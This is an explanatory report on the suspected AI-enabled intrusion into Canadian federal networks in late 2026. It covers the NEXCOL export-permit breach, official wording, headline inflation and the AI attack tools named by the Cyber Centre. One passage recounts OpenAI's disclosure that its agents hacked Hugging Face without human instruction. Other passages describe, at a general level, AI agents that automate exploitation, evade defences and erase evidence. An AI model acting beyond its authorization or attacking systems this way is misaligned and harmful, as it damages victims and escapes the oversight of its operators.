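# The role of AI in the late-2026 cyberattacks on Canadian government networks

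## The breach of Canadian government networks and how an intrusion works

On 30 November 2026 the Government of Canada disclosed that it had detected unauthorized activity on its networks over the preceding weeks. Officials said the attackers appeared to be using AI-enabled tools, meaning software that uses an AI model to choose, write or carry out some steps of an attack. As of 5 December no minister or agency had publicly said which stages of the intrusion involved AI, and press reports had not established this either. Officials have confirmed that information was compromised in only one system, New Export Controls Online (NEXCOL), which handles permits for exporting controlled goods. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign and trade ministry, says about 125,000 documents and about 4,600 people and organizations were affected.

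### The federal bodies involved

The Office of the Chief Information Officer, part of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, coordinates the response across government and issued the first disclosure. Global Affairs Canada runs NEXCOL. The Department of National Defence is responsible for the online portal for applications to join the Canadian Armed Forces.

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence and cyber defence agency, does much of the technical work together with its Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre). The Cyber Centre helps defend federal networks and publishes warnings for other Canadian organizations. It responded to 3,216 incidents in the fiscal year 2025-26, up from 2,561 a year earlier, according to CSE figures cited in *Federal cyberattack disrupts military hiring, exposes export files* (Wilson, 2026). These figures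 include incidents of every kind, and Canada publishes no official count of those that were AI-assisted.

### The sequence of events

The attacks began before December, although much of the news about them dates from that month. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026), released on the evening of 30 November, referred to detections over "the past several weeks" but gave no starting date. The intruders may have been inside the networks for some time before anyone detected them.

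Global Affairs Canada learned of the NEXCOL breach on 25 November. Its staff found the breach after the wider activity had come to light, according to the department's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026). The department took NEXCOL offline, added protective measures, tested the system and restored all services on 28 November. The minister's statement gives 25 November only as the day the department became aware of the breach, though some reports give it as the day the breach happened. National Defence also took down a web page on 25 November after noticing suspicious activity, it later told CBC News.

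In the first public statement, on 30 November, the Chief Information Officer left out most of this. *Federal government detects potential AI-powered cyberthreat* (2026), a Canadian Press story in the Brandon Sun, noted that the officer did not identify the affected systems or say whether data had been breached. Foreign Affairs Minister Anita Anand named NEXCOL in her own statement the same day. She added that she had directed officials that day to contact the affected users, five days after the department learned of the breach.

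On the morning of Tuesday 1 December, Prime Minister Mark Carney told reporters that there had been "some data compromise", but did not specify the data or the entities it belonged to, as Caruso-Moro (2026) reported in *Canada targeted in cyberattack, PM Carney says some data compromised*. Defence Minister David McGuinty said that officials had temporarily shut several websites, including the military recruitment site, and were still working out how many people the breach affected, according to an Associated Press story in the Jamaica Gleaner, *Canada confirms gov’t data stolen in cyberattack* (2026). Later that day, Anand gave the two figures and said her department had contacted everyone affected, as Caruso-Moro and Niari (2026) reported in *More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack*.

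Both figures are approximate and provisional. The department introduces them with "at this point" in its text, which Prokerala's *Canada says 125,000 govt files affected in cyber breach* (2026) quotes at length. The "more than" in the CTV headline does not appear in that text.

McGuinty said on 2 December that the apparent attack was under control and that he had nothing new on who was behind it or how much damage it had done (Bronskill, *Il est difficile d'attribuer un mobile à la cyberattaque du fédéral*, 2026). On 3 December the Cyber Centre said that no incident other than the "serious breach" of export control data had compromised information (The Canadian Press, *Cybersecurity centre reports no new breaches from apparent attack on federal networks*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

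The Cyber Centre said on 3 December that officials had taken the recruitment portal offline as a precaution because of suspicious activity, and that no data was lost. The outage kept would-be recruits from starting an application online at a time when the forces were trying to hire as many people as possible. On this account, the only publicly known data breach was at NEXCOL. Earlier accounts had made the portal incident sound like a second one. Wilson wrote on 2 December that the breach had reached National Defence and that McGuinty had confirmed an attack on the recruitment site. McGuinty said the same day that no important document had been lost, which left open whether less important ones had been.

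Nobody in government has named the attackers. McGuinty said they might be criminals, state actors or hackers, and that legal or other "limitations" might keep the CSE from naming them publicly. Trinh (2026), in *Why some defence companies feel exposed after the AI Cyberattack on Canada*, still described the intruder as unidentified on 5 December. The head of a robotics company, speaking anonymously, told her he believed Russia was involved, perhaps because of Canada's support for Ukraine. Attribution, a finding about who carried out an attack, is separate from a finding about the tools they used.

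### What NEXCOL holds

Companies use NEXCOL to apply for permits to export military goods and services, including arms, ammunition, armoured vehicles and surveillance aircraft. Applicants range from firms with thousands of employees and offices abroad to small start-ups. Al Vigier, chief executive of Caseway, an AI automation company with government and military contracts, told Trinh that the records show what a company exports, who buys it, who the end user is and where it goes. For a defence company, he said, that is the whole product line and customer list in one place. Caseway had received no notice that the breach affected it.

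A foreign intelligence service could learn more from the collection than from any single file. Wilson cites a CBC News interview in which Ali Dehghantanha, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity at the University of Guelph, called the data "a map for spies". It can reveal who builds Canadian military technology and where that technology ends up. The robotics executive made a similar point to CTV and added that the files could expose capabilities that companies have never made public. He noted that more than half of Canada's defence exports go to the United States, so the files may also contain American customers' details.

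There is also a risk of follow-on fraud. Someone with a real application number and customer name can write a convincing phishing message, a fake email that tricks its reader into opening a file or giving up a password. Vigier expects attackers to use AI to write such messages. His warning is about what may happen to the companies next, and is not evidence of how anyone got into NEXCOL.

### "Affected", "compromised" or "stolen"

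The coverage uses "affected" and "stolen" almost interchangeably, but they mean different things. An intruder can affect a document by opening, altering or locking it, without removing it from the network. To steal it, the intruder has to get a copy out.

| Who used the word | Date | Word | What it described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carney, quoted by Caruso-Moro | 1 December | "some data compromise" | Government data, no amount given |
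| McGuinty, paraphrased by the Associated Press in the Jamaica Gleaner | 1 December | stolen | Government data, no amount given |
| Global Affairs Canada, quoted by Prokerala | 1 December | "affected" | Both the 4,600 people and organizations and the 125,000 documents |
| CTV reporters Caruso-Moro and Niari | 1 December | compromised | The 125,000 documents |
| CTV reporter Trinh | 5 December | stolen; accessed | Data of the 4,600; the 125,000 documents |

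The table follows CTV and the Canadian Press in dating the Global Affairs text to Tuesday, 1 December; Prokerala dates it to Wednesday. *Export data breach affected 4,600 people, organizations and 125,000 documents* (2026), a Canadian Press story on iNFOnews.ca, uses the department's own word.

The phrase "125,000 stolen documents" seems to come from joining two ministers' remarks. The Associated Press story that first reported McGuinty as saying data had been stolen gave no document count. The next day, SecurityWeek's copy of the agency's report, *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026), carried a summary line that had him saying the stolen data included 125,000 documents. Another summary line on the same page attributes the number to Anand and calls the documents "affected". McGuinty's remark makes it likely that the attackers took some data, but it is unknown how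 many of the 125,000 documents they copied, so "affected" is the safer word for the total.

### The stages of an intrusion

To work out what AI did in an attack, we have to break the attack into parts. There are commonly five: reconnaissance, finding a weakness, exploiting it, moving through the network, and taking data out. Suppose a provincial ministry runs a website where beekeepers apply for permits to move their hives. The beekeepers upload forms, and the website passes them to an archive on the ministry's internal network, where staff read them. The upload page depends on a component from an outside supplier. Ten days ago the supplier announced a vulnerability in the component, a flaw that an attacker can use, and released a patch to fix it, but the ministry has not installed the patch yet.

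An attacker could work by hand or use a script, which is a program that follows a fixed set of instructions. A script is fast and cheap to run, but it works only in situations its author foresaw. An AI agent is a large language model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using software tools and reacting to what they return. A large language model is an AI model trained on text and code that can write and correct programs. "AI-enabled tool" is a broader term that covers both agents and otherwise ordinary scripts that call on a language model once, to write a single message or a few lines of code.

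Reconnaissance means learning what the target runs. A person would browse the permit site and note the upload component and its version. A script would send the same query to thousands of websites, including this one, and store the replies. An agent could read those replies, recognise the outdated component and go on to the supplier's documentation without a new instruction. Reconnaissance does not require AI and happens all the time, and a system that has been scanned has not necessarily been breached. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Statement on People's Republic of China reconnaissance of Canadian systems*, an older warning about a different matter, described a state-sponsored group that had scanned numerous Canadian domains over several months. It called such scanning "a low-level but constant cyber threat".

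The attacker then needs a weakness. Someone working by hand would look up the component's version in public lists of known flaws and find the ten-day-old announcement. A skilled person might also spend days testing the page for an unlisted flaw. A script can do the lookup on a vast scale but misses any flaw not on its list. An agent can do the lookup and also search for new flaws by examining code or testing how the page behaves. A flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix is called a zero-day. Reuters reported on 30 November, in CP24's *Canada detects unauthorized AI cyber intrusion across government networks* (2026), that attackers and researchers increasingly use AI models to find obscure vulnerabilities in widely used software. That describes autumn 2026 in general, and Canadian officials have not said whether the intruders in their networks used a zero-day or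 an old flaw.

Exploiting the weakness means using it to gain access. An attacker can rarely use a published description of a flaw unchanged against a particular site, so a person tries something, reads the error message, changes the attempt and tries again, perhaps for an afternoon. A script makes one prepared attempt, and if the ministry has set up its server in an unusual way, the attempt fails and the script moves on to the next website. Like the person, the agent can read the error and rewrite its code, but it can do so within minutes and on many sites at once.

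An attacker who has gained access to the beekeepers' website still has to move through the network to reach the archive. Every network is laid out differently, so this stage has traditionally required a human operator to look around the web server, work out which other machines it connects to and find a way into them. A script can try a few standard routes, but an AI agent can read what it finds on the server, infer that the archive exists and plan a route to it. The agent may also misread the layout and waste effort or set off an alarm.

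AI may matter least at the stage where intruders take the data out. Once the archive is open, a short script can copy every permit in it overnight. A person would be slower but more selective. An agent could be both fast and selective, reading the forms first and copying only those from, say, the largest honey producers. A large theft is not a sign of AI, because an ordinary script could copy 125,000 documents from an open archive as well as an agent could.

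Real attackers mix these methods. A person might choose the target, let an agent work on the flaw and use a script to copy the files. The term "AI-enabled tools" would describe that attack as accurately as one in which an agent did nearly everything. The public record of the Canadian intrusion covers little more than the final stage. Someone reached documents in NEXCOL and probably took some of them, but how they got in has not been published.

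The government warned on 30 November that it might take public pages offline while it applied patches. Carney said the next day that vulnerabilities around the world called for "a series of patches and fixes", at a much faster pace than in the past. Trinh wrote that the patches were meant to stop the intruder from moving further into the network. Patches correct flaws in software, so their use suggests that officials were worried about vulnerabilities and not only about, for instance, stolen passwords. The use of patches does not show which flaw let the intruder into NEXCOL, or whether a person, a script or an AI model found it.

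## What Canadian officials said about AI's role

Canadian officials made one direct claim about AI in this incident, and they qualified it. On 30 November, the Office of the Chief Information Officer wrote that the activity on federal networks "appears" to come from attackers using AI-enabled tools. Foreign Affairs Minister Anita Anand repeated the wording in a statement that day. The other remarks in the table below are about cyberattacks in general or what governments should do about AI.

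The office and Anand issued written statements. The spoken remarks come from news stories, which quote a few words at a time. Prime Minister Mark Carney's remarks appear in ABC News' *Carney says data compromised in Canadian cyberattack* (2026) and The Canadian Press' *'We are not doomed'* (2026). An earlier version of *'We are not doomed'*, by Karadeglija (2026), covers a conference speech by Scott Jones, chief of the CSE.

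| Date | Who | Words about AI | What they concern | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Office of the Chief Information Officer | "appears to be the result of malicious cyber threat actors using AI-enabled tools" | This incident: several weeks of activity on federal networks | Qualified |
| 30 November | The Cyber Centre, as the same office summarized it | "AI helps threat actors find and use them more quickly" ("them" being known techniques and vulnerabilities) | Attacks in general | Unqualified |
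| 30 November | Anand | The office's wording, repeated | The same activity, as background to the NEXCOL breach | Qualified |
| 1 December | Carney, in ABC News | AI-driven attacks are a growing threat to national security (paraphrase) | Attacks in general | Unqualified |
| 2 December | Carney, in The Canadian Press | The next six months will be "essential" for international "measures of AI safety" | Policy | No claim about the incident |
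| 2 December | Jones, in Karadeglija | AI "will aid in the automation of attacks" | Attacks in general | Unqualified, as a prediction |

### What "appears" leaves open

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat stated definitely that the government had detected unauthorized activity. It used "appears" only for the explanation that malicious actors caused the activity and used AI-enabled tools, and it did not indicate whether it was surer of one part than the other. Two days later, Defence Minister David McGuinty spoke of an attack that was under control, so officials probably had little doubt left that the activity was malicious. None of the later remarks in the table makes the claim about AI firmer.

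The office did not say what it based the word "appears" on, so a reader cannot tell whether this was a nearly finished finding or a first impression. Investigators might have recovered one of the tools and worked out most of what it does. Or they might have seen only its effects, such as attempts that came faster than a person could make them, and inferred that AI was involved.

The office also referred to several weeks of events as a single "activity" and did not say how many separate incidents there were. The claim about AI-enabled tools may therefore apply to all of them or only some.

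The office's phrase "threat actors using" tools suggests that officials thought people or groups had chosen to use AI in the attack. McGuinty's list of possible culprits on 2 December (criminals, state actors, hackers) is consistent with that reading. Canadians might have wondered whether an AI agent had instead acted on its own. Over the summer, as Karadeglija recalls, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, an AI startup, without any human instructing them to. Other companies followed with disclosures of their own, and the reports helped fuel public alarm about AI safety. Even if people launched the attack on Canada's networks, they could still have left most of the decisions to the software once it was running.

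Anand's statement adds no new evidence. Its clause about AI, as published by Global Affairs Canada, matches the office's clause word for word. The sentence containing it links to the office's statement and describes the activity on government networks as a whole. Anand's only comment on NEXCOL itself was that the breach "was uncovered following" the detection of that activity.

"Following" gives the order of events and does not necessarily mean that the same intruder was responsible, since checks prompted by one attack can uncover an earlier one by someone else. A connection is still likely. Karadeglija described the breach as part of a broader pattern, and Anand presumably mentioned the wider activity because her officials thought the breach belonged to it. But Anand did not say that whoever opened the NEXCOL files had used AI to do it.

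### The Cyber Centre's account of what AI does

After describing the incident, the office summarized the Cyber Centre's reporting on attackers in general. It wrote that more of them are using "automated and AI-enabled tools", which can link "multiple stages" of an attack, run them without a person at each step, and repeat the attack on one target after another. Many of the techniques and vulnerabilities are well known, but AI helps attackers find and use them faster, which gives organizations less time to respond.

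On the beekeepers' permit site described earlier, linking stages would mean that a tool finds the outdated upload component and immediately attacks it, without anyone having to read the scan result and start another program. The tool could then repeat the sequence against every other organization that uses the component.

The attackers' speed matters here because a patch exists but the ministry has not installed it. If attackers need a month to turn a published flaw into a working attack, a ministry that installs its patches within two weeks is safe from that attack. If they need only a day, the same ministry, patching just as quickly, is exposed for most of those two weeks.

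Of the five stages of an intrusion, this account links AI to finding a weakness and exploiting it. The office did not specify which "multiple stages" the tools can link, or separately mention moving through a network or taking data out. It described automated and AI-enabled tools together, and some of what it described does not require AI, since an ordinary script can also run several steps in order and repeat them on thousands of websites. The office credited AI by name only with greater speed in finding and using what is already known.

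This is the closest thing to an official account of AI's role in the Canadian intrusion, but the office worded it as a general trend. It wrote about what such tools "can" do and about "organizations" in the plural, and it linked to a separate Cyber Centre advisory. It did not say that the intruders on federal networks had linked several stages or used well-known flaws.

Some evidence suggests that the account fits this case anyway. Anand said that her officials were working with the Cyber Centre on the NEXCOL breach, so its staff knew about the incident first-hand. The office also wrote that other organizations in Canada and around the world had detected "similar incidents", as one would expect from tools that repeat an attack across many targets. It warned that departments might take public pages offline while they applied patches, which is a sensible precaution when attackers can exploit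 a flaw before staff have fixed it.

These reasons are suggestive at best. The office did not explain how the other incidents were similar, and it could have meant the flaw, the kind of target or the use of AI. A department might also take a page offline to patch a flaw that nobody knew about until the attack, in which case the Cyber Centre's point about well-known vulnerabilities would not apply. The account is a reasonable guess at what happened in Canada, but officials have so far given it on the record only as a description of attacks in general.

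The government was already thinking about AI-enabled attacks. The links under the office's statement included a federal policy notice on cyber security readiness in the "frontier artificial intelligence era", frontier AI being the most capable models of the day. Officials who expect AI-enabled attacks may recognize one sooner, but they may also suspect AI on thin evidence, which is another reason to want to know what "appears" was based on.

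### Remarks by Carney, McGuinty and Jones

Carney spoke to reporters on 1 December, before Anand gave any figures for the damage. He discussed AI in general terms. ABC News reported that he warned that AI-driven attacks were a growing threat to Canada's national security and pressed for international cooperation against them. CTV ran a clip of his remarks, alongside The Canadian Press story, under the headline "Speed with which you have to act is much faster".

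The prime minister's remark about speed agrees with the Cyber Centre's account, but it is weak evidence that attackers moved unusually fast through Canadian networks. The remark is about what defenders now have to do, and a prime minister would have had the Cyber Centre's advice before he spoke.

By the next day Carney had turned to policy. He told reporters in Ottawa that the coming six months would be essential to determining how well "the leading AI countries" bring together safety measures. He had already proposed a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. He said Canada had much to contribute, citing its AI expertise, companies such as the AI developer Cohere, and its experience in making international organizations work. The government would pursue the matter through the G7, the G20 and "ad hoc coalitions". Carney evidently considered AI-enabled attacks a serious problem, and the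 breach gave him an occasion to argue for his existing plan. He did not discuss which parts of this attack involved AI, and his argument did not depend on it.

McGuinty, whose portfolio includes the CSE, talked mainly about the response. On 2 December he said that the agency had been installing digital patches and working with partners in Canada and abroad around the clock for days, Reevely (2026) reported in *Bosses must treat digital breaches as more than tech issues* for The Logic, a Canadian business and technology news site. Asked where the attacks were coming from and why, McGuinty told reporters that he was "not in a position to offer any insight", and he said nothing in these remarks about what AI did.

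Jones probably knew more about the technical side than either politician. He had spent most of his earlier career at the CSE and took it over in October, after running Shared Services Canada, in effect the federal government's IT department. But his appearance on 2 December was a scheduled speech at InCyber, a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa, not a briefing on the breach.

In it he spoke about AI in general terms. He said AI would help automate attacks and aid cyber criminals, and could also aid defenders. "Software today is more secure than it was yesterday," he told the audience. He asked people to get used to occasional disruptions of digital services, as drivers put up with a traffic jam after an accident, and said this was neither a crisis nor a panic.

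Much of the speech was not about AI. Reevely reported that Jones urged senior leaders not to leave cybersecurity to their IT departments and to rehearse their recovery plans under stress. An organization should know, for example, what it would do if its email or phones stopped working. Jones also reminded them that important systems can fail without an attack, citing recent outages at Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration, both of which began with botched upgrades.

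Jones's comment about automation closely resembles the Cyber Centre's account. The Cyber Centre is part of the agency he runs, so the two should count as one institution's view of the trend. Jones's tone was calmer than Carney's, but they did not contradict each other. Carney argued that AI-enabled attacks call for international action, and Jones argued that organizations can prepare for them and recover.

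### What officials left unsaid

The statements and remarks from 30 November to 3 December leave out most of what an outsider would need in order to judge AI's role:

- Officials named no tool and no AI model. They also did not say whether the attackers used a commercial service, a model that anyone can download, or something they had built themselves.
- They did not say at which stages of the intrusion the attackers used AI. The Cyber Centre's account mentions finding and using weaknesses, but only for attacks in general.
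- They did not say whether the attackers used a zero-day. The Cyber Centre's remark that many of the vulnerabilities are well known leaves room for some that are not.
- They did not say how much people directed the work. "Using AI-enabled tools" could describe someone who approved each step, or someone who set a goal and came back the next morning.
- They did not name the attackers or say whether one group was behind all the activity.
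- They did not say what evidence pointed to AI in the first place.

The dates are also incomplete. "The past several weeks" could mean most of the autumn or only part of November. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had commented on reports of activity aimed at federal websites as early as 29 September, in its *Statement regarding reported activity targeting Government of Canada websites* (2026). The office did not mention that episode when it disclosed the new one.

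Officials gave few reasons for holding back, and those mostly concerned the attackers' identity. McGuinty's "limitations" were on what the CSE could say about who was responsible. Carney went a little further on 3 December, though he did not name anyone. When a reporter asked whether the government would reveal who was behind the attack, he said it was possible to "narrow the field of state and non-state actors", Trinh reported.

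None of this explains why officials said nothing about the tools. The office said that the investigation was continuing, and officials may not have known the details yet. They may also have worried that a detailed account would show the intruders which of their methods investigators had noticed. That is a common concern in such cases, but neither the office nor Anand gave it as a reason. Without those details, an organization that has seen something odd on its own network cannot tell from the office's statement whether it is facing one of the "similar incidents".

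Some of the criticism has come from the defence industry, whose export records were in NEXCOL. The robotics executive who spoke anonymously to Trinh was frustrated that the federal government did not seem to understand how AI had changed the rules of engagement. He called the situation "a cyber war" and feared that continued attacks could stall Canada's plans to build up its own defence industry. He mainly criticized the government's preparedness and took AI's importance for granted. He offered no information about the intrusion that officials had not already given, so his comments do not show how much AI contributed to it.

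Members of Parliament had little chance to question the CSE before the disclosure. Jones was at the Standing Committee on National Defence on 26 November, according to a photo caption in Karadeglija's story. That was one day after Global Affairs learned of the NEXCOL breach and four days before the public did. Unless committee members had heard about the breach privately, they could not have known to ask him about it.

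## What The Logic and other newsrooms reported

Reporters found out more about the damage than about the attackers' tools. Most of what they published about AI came from the two official statements of 30 November. Their other sources were mainly ministers and people in the defence industry, who talked about AI-enabled attacks in general or what might happen next.

### The briefing in The Logic

Reevely (2026), in *AI-assisted cyberattacks hit Canadian government networks*, covered the disclosure for The Logic in five sentences. The Logic dated the briefing 1 December and last updated it early that afternoon. It seems to have published no further report on the breach on 4 December.

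Reevely's first two sentences relay the government's announcements. The chief information officer had warned that some websites might go down while staff applied new defences "against hackers using AI tools", after defenders noticed unauthorized activity over several weeks. Anand had said that "at least one breach" affected the permit system. The links in these sentences lead to the two official statements, and Reevely quotes no interview of his own.

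Reevely shortened the office's statement and left out the word "appears". He also made the defences sound specific to AI, although a patch closes a flaw to every attacker, whether a person, a script or an AI model. The wording "at least one" was careful on 1 December, because the Cyber Centre did not say until 3 December that no other incident had compromised information.

Under the heading "Talking point", Reevely writes that the Cyber Centre warned in September that AI agents were targeting publicly available websites, including the government's. In November it published a fuller advisory on tools that use AI to automate and speed up hacking, and named Artex, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI as popular ones. Reevely adds that large language models can write and debug code, and that people can easily use those abilities to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

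An advisory about attackers in general names the three tools, and "popular" describes their overall use. Reevely does not write that the intruders on federal networks used any of them. He also reports no evidence connecting one to NEXCOL, such as an investigator's statement that traces of it were on the system's servers.

Someone skimming the briefing could still think investigators had identified the tools used in the attacks. The headline is about AI-assisted attacks on Canadian government networks, and these three are the only hacking tools named below it. The sentence just before them is about AI agents targeting the government's own websites. The advisory also came out the same month Global Affairs learned of the breach, so a reader could mistake it for a list of tools suspected in the breach.

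The briefing's last link, to an earlier feature in The Logic about security vulnerabilities and Anthropic's AI model Mythos, could mislead in the same way. Reevely uses the feature to support his general point about language models and does not suggest that anyone used Mythos against Canada.

That general point is about finding and exploiting a weakness, the same two stages that the Cyber Centre's account links to AI. The briefing doesn't count as a second source for that account, because Reevely took most of his background from the agency's own publications.

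### What other newsrooms added

CBC News attributed its explanation of the web page taken down on 25 November to National Defence and its assessment of the export files to Ali Dehghantanha. Neither remark, as other outlets relayed it, was about AI.

McGuinty told reporters on 1 December that the attacks had affected "a few" departments, including his own, Caruso-Moro reported for CTV News. He would not say whether they had compromised Canadians' personal data, and said he was not in a position to specify when they took place. Attacks on several departments would be consistent with either an AI-enabled tool or an ordinary script repeating an attack on one target after another.

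The same day, Carney began his warning about AI with "As a general point". Later, Caruso-Moro and Niari quoted Anand as saying that cyberattacks would become "more pervasive with new technologies and AI". She planned to raise the subject with NATO foreign ministers the next day. Both spoke on the record about future cyberattacks, not about any stage of this one.

The Canadian Press, in a story carried by BNN Bloomberg, reported a further remark by Carney on 3 December. He said the cyber threat had changed "quite dramatically" over the previous six months, citing the speed of AI in breaching defences and technology companies' warnings about the need to secure systems against advanced quantum computers. Nobody has suggested that the intruders had a quantum computer. Breaching defences corresponds roughly to exploiting a weakness, so a named source did connect AI with a stage of an attack, but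 he was again describing the general threat.

Carney added that Canada would use its own offensive cyber capabilities "if appropriate". To do that, the government would have to know who the attackers were, and it might not learn that from identifying their tools.

A Reuters story in CP24 put the disclosure in the context of other security problems that autumn. It reported that people in computer security had begun to speak of "Black October" after a series of high-profile breaches attributed to AI tools. In October hackers stole US$6 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. European governments also took websites offline after researchers used AI to find long-hidden vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

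Reuters did not name anyone who used the phrase "Black October" or say who had attributed the breaches to AI. The PHP episode resembles Canada's warning that it might take pages offline to apply patches. Federal staff may have been fixing some of the same flaws, though Reuters did not report that they were, or that NEXCOL runs on PHP.

The only unnamed source in CTV's coverage with a theory about the attack was the robotics executive who told Trinh he suspected Russia. His theory did not address how the attackers used AI, and he gave no sign of having seen the investigators' findings.

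Trinh also called NEXCOL the "primary target" of the attack, without giving a source. This matters for the reconnaissance stage because, if the attackers singled out NEXCOL, someone probably knew what it held and wanted those files. But the attackers may not have chosen it if a tool tried the same flaw on many federal websites and happened to succeed there. Officials have confirmed a compromise of information only at NEXCOL, which fits both explanations.

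### Headlines and the official wording

Officials had used the word "appears", and some newsrooms kept that doubt. The Canadian Press story in the Brandon Sun has "potential" in its headline and "may be", which is slightly weaker than "appears", in its text. The Associated Press used "suspected" in ABC News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026) and, through NPR, in WNYC's *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026).

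Other editors dropped the qualification when they wrote their own headlines for agency stories. Deccan Chronicle's *Canada Detects AI-Enabled Cyberattack on Government Networks* (2026) is also an Associated Press story, but its headline omits "suspected". Reuters wrote that hackers "appear to be using" AI-enabled tools, but BNN Bloomberg's headline for the same story, *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026), presents the use of AI as established.

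CP24 ran that story under a headline about an "unauthorized AI cyber intrusion". The official statement used "unauthorized" to describe the activity, but putting the word before "AI" suggests that software had broken in by itself, which no official had claimed. A caption on the same page uses the more cautious phrase "potentially linked".

The official sentence expresses doubt with the verb "appears". That doubt can easily be lost when an editor shortens the clause to "AI-enabled cyberattack", because keeping it takes an extra word and headlines are short. The verb "detects" adds to the problem by making the use of AI sound like something officials observed, when they had detected activity and AI was part of their explanation for it.

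Specialist coverage had the same mismatch between headline and text. Markovic (2026) covered the disclosure for Help Net Security, a cybersecurity news site, in *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack*. The story's summary correctly separates "suspected" AI activity from a "confirmed" breach, but the headline does not.

The Irish Times' *Canada latest target in wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, uses the qualifier "apparently" in a photo caption but has no qualifier in its headline. According to the caption, Anand said that hackers apparently used AI tools to breach the permit system itself. In her written statement, she had used that wording about the wider activity on federal networks, and said that the breach was discovered after that activity.

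The government had said that the breach was certain and that AI appeared to have been used. The headline on BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reversed which claim was uncertain. *AI-assisted cyberattack appears to have breached Canada's military export system, government says* (Nichols, 2026) presents the use of AI as a fact and the breach as likely.

Agence France-Presse (AFP) expressed doubt about AI's role in its first story but not in a later one. The New Indian Express' *Canada says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack* (2026) carried the first version, which has quotation marks around "AI-enabled" and the word "suspected" in the opening sentence. After Carney spoke on 1 December, Digital Journal ran the agency's story as *Canada PM says data compromised in AI-enabled hack* (2026). According to its summary, Carney said that a cyberattack aided by AI had compromised data.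 In the remarks CTV quoted, he confirmed "some data compromise" and then spoke about AI in general. The AFP version combines the two into a single claim about this attack.

Two sites used the stronger word "confirmed". Slashdot, a technology discussion site, did so in *Canada Joins UK, European Commission In Reporting AI-Assisted Cyberattack* (2026), which summarizes a report from The Register. Paktechstan did so in Faisal's *Canada Confirms AI-Enabled Hackers Breached Its Military Export Permit System* (2026), which quotes Anand's sentence, including the word "appears", a few lines below the headline.

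ThreatRoundup, a small site, was also careful. Its *Hackers Got Into Canada’s Military Export Permit System* (2026), a summary of a story in The Hacker News, lists the evidence for AI among the things that remain unconfirmed and adds that neither official statement explains the claim.

The table compares the wording of some of these headlines with the wording elsewhere in the same stories.

| Story | Origin | Headline | Text, summary or caption |
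|---|---|---|---|
| Brandon Sun | The Canadian Press | "potential AI-powered cyberthreat" | "may be the result of" |
| ABC News | Associated Press | "suspected AI-assisted cyberattack" | "apparently involving" |
| The New Indian Express | AFP | "'AI-enabled' cyberattack" | "suspected" |
| CP24 | Reuters | "unauthorized AI cyber intrusion" | "appear to be using" |
| The Irish Times | The New York Times | "wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks" | "apparently used" |
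| Digital Journal | AFP | "AI-enabled hack" | "aided by artificial intelligence" |
| Faisal | Paktechstan | "Confirms AI-Enabled Hackers" | "has confirmed"; also quotes Anand's "appears" |

The agencies' first stories all relied on the government's announcement, so they repeated a single official claim that AI was used, with varying confidence. Someone who saw several of these headlines might wrongly think that several newsrooms had established this independently.

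CTV's wording also became firmer during the week. On 1 December Caruso-Moro wrote of "apparent AI activity". On 5 December Trinh wrote that the government said it had contained "a cyberattack enabled by artificial intelligence". No official is known to have dropped the qualifier "appears" between those dates.

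## The AI attack tools named by Canada's cyber agency and what they do

On 21 November 2026, nine days before the government disclosed the intrusion, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned Canadian organizations about AI-enabled attack tools and named three of them: Artex, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI. Reevely, writing in The Logic, took the names from this advisory, *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also linked to it in the 30 November statement, in a passage about attackers in general. That link is the closest officials have come to connecting a particular tool with the breach.

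### What the Cyber Centre observed

The three programs are what the Cyber Centre calls offensive security tools, meaning software for attacking computer systems. Companies use such tools to test their own defences, but criminals also use them to attack others. They existed long before today's language models. More recently, the agency had seen tools with built-in AI that could do work that used to need a person.

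The Cyber Centre searched worldwide for the infrastructure behind these tools, roughly the servers that run them. Artex accounted for about 46% of what it identified, CyberStrikeAI for 28%, PentAGI for 14%, and several others for the rest. These figures indicate how common each tool is, but they are a poor measure of how much harm it does. They may include servers used for lawful security tests, and a server that attacked one company may count the same as one that attacked a thousand.

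The agency also knew of activity aimed at Canadian organizations from servers running Artex. It had gone on for several months and was continuing "across multiple sectors", and the agency had not attributed it to anyone. Such targeting means that the tools can reach Canadian systems, but the Cyber Centre cautioned that it "is not an indication of compromise". "Organizations" could include federal departments, or only companies and hospitals. An operator can also use one server for several jobs, so activity from a server running Artex does not necessarily involve Artex.

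By 30 November, the government had been detecting unauthorized activity for "several weeks", so Cyber Centre staff may already have known about some of it when they wrote the advisory, and it may have been one reason they wrote it. But the Treasury Board may have linked to the advisory only because it was the agency's newest publication on the subject.

The agency recalled the 29 September statement on federal websites from its Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and added that the reports behind it had included "suspected" AI agent activity. The Logic's briefing left out the word "suspected". Earlier in September, the agency had also warned that attackers were using AI to find and attack industrial control systems left open to the internet. These computers run machinery in places such as factories and water plants.

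### Which stages AI speeds up, and what to do about it

The Cyber Centre wrote in November that reconnaissance and exploitation "that once took days or weeks can now take minutes". It added that an AI agent can find weak points in a network, get past defences, install malicious software and erase the evidence in one stream of activity. The Treasury Board briefly mentioned in its statement that such tools can link and automate several stages of an attack, but it did not list the stages.

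The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's earlier *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), issued on 25 October, describes movement through networks more plainly. The agency said a hacking group had used Artex to search for targets, test ways in, explore the networks it had entered and seek greater access. It considered the reusable framework more important than the group's identity because others could also use it.

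The agency wrote in both documents that attacks are not yet fully autonomous. People still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation, while machines do more of the work in between.

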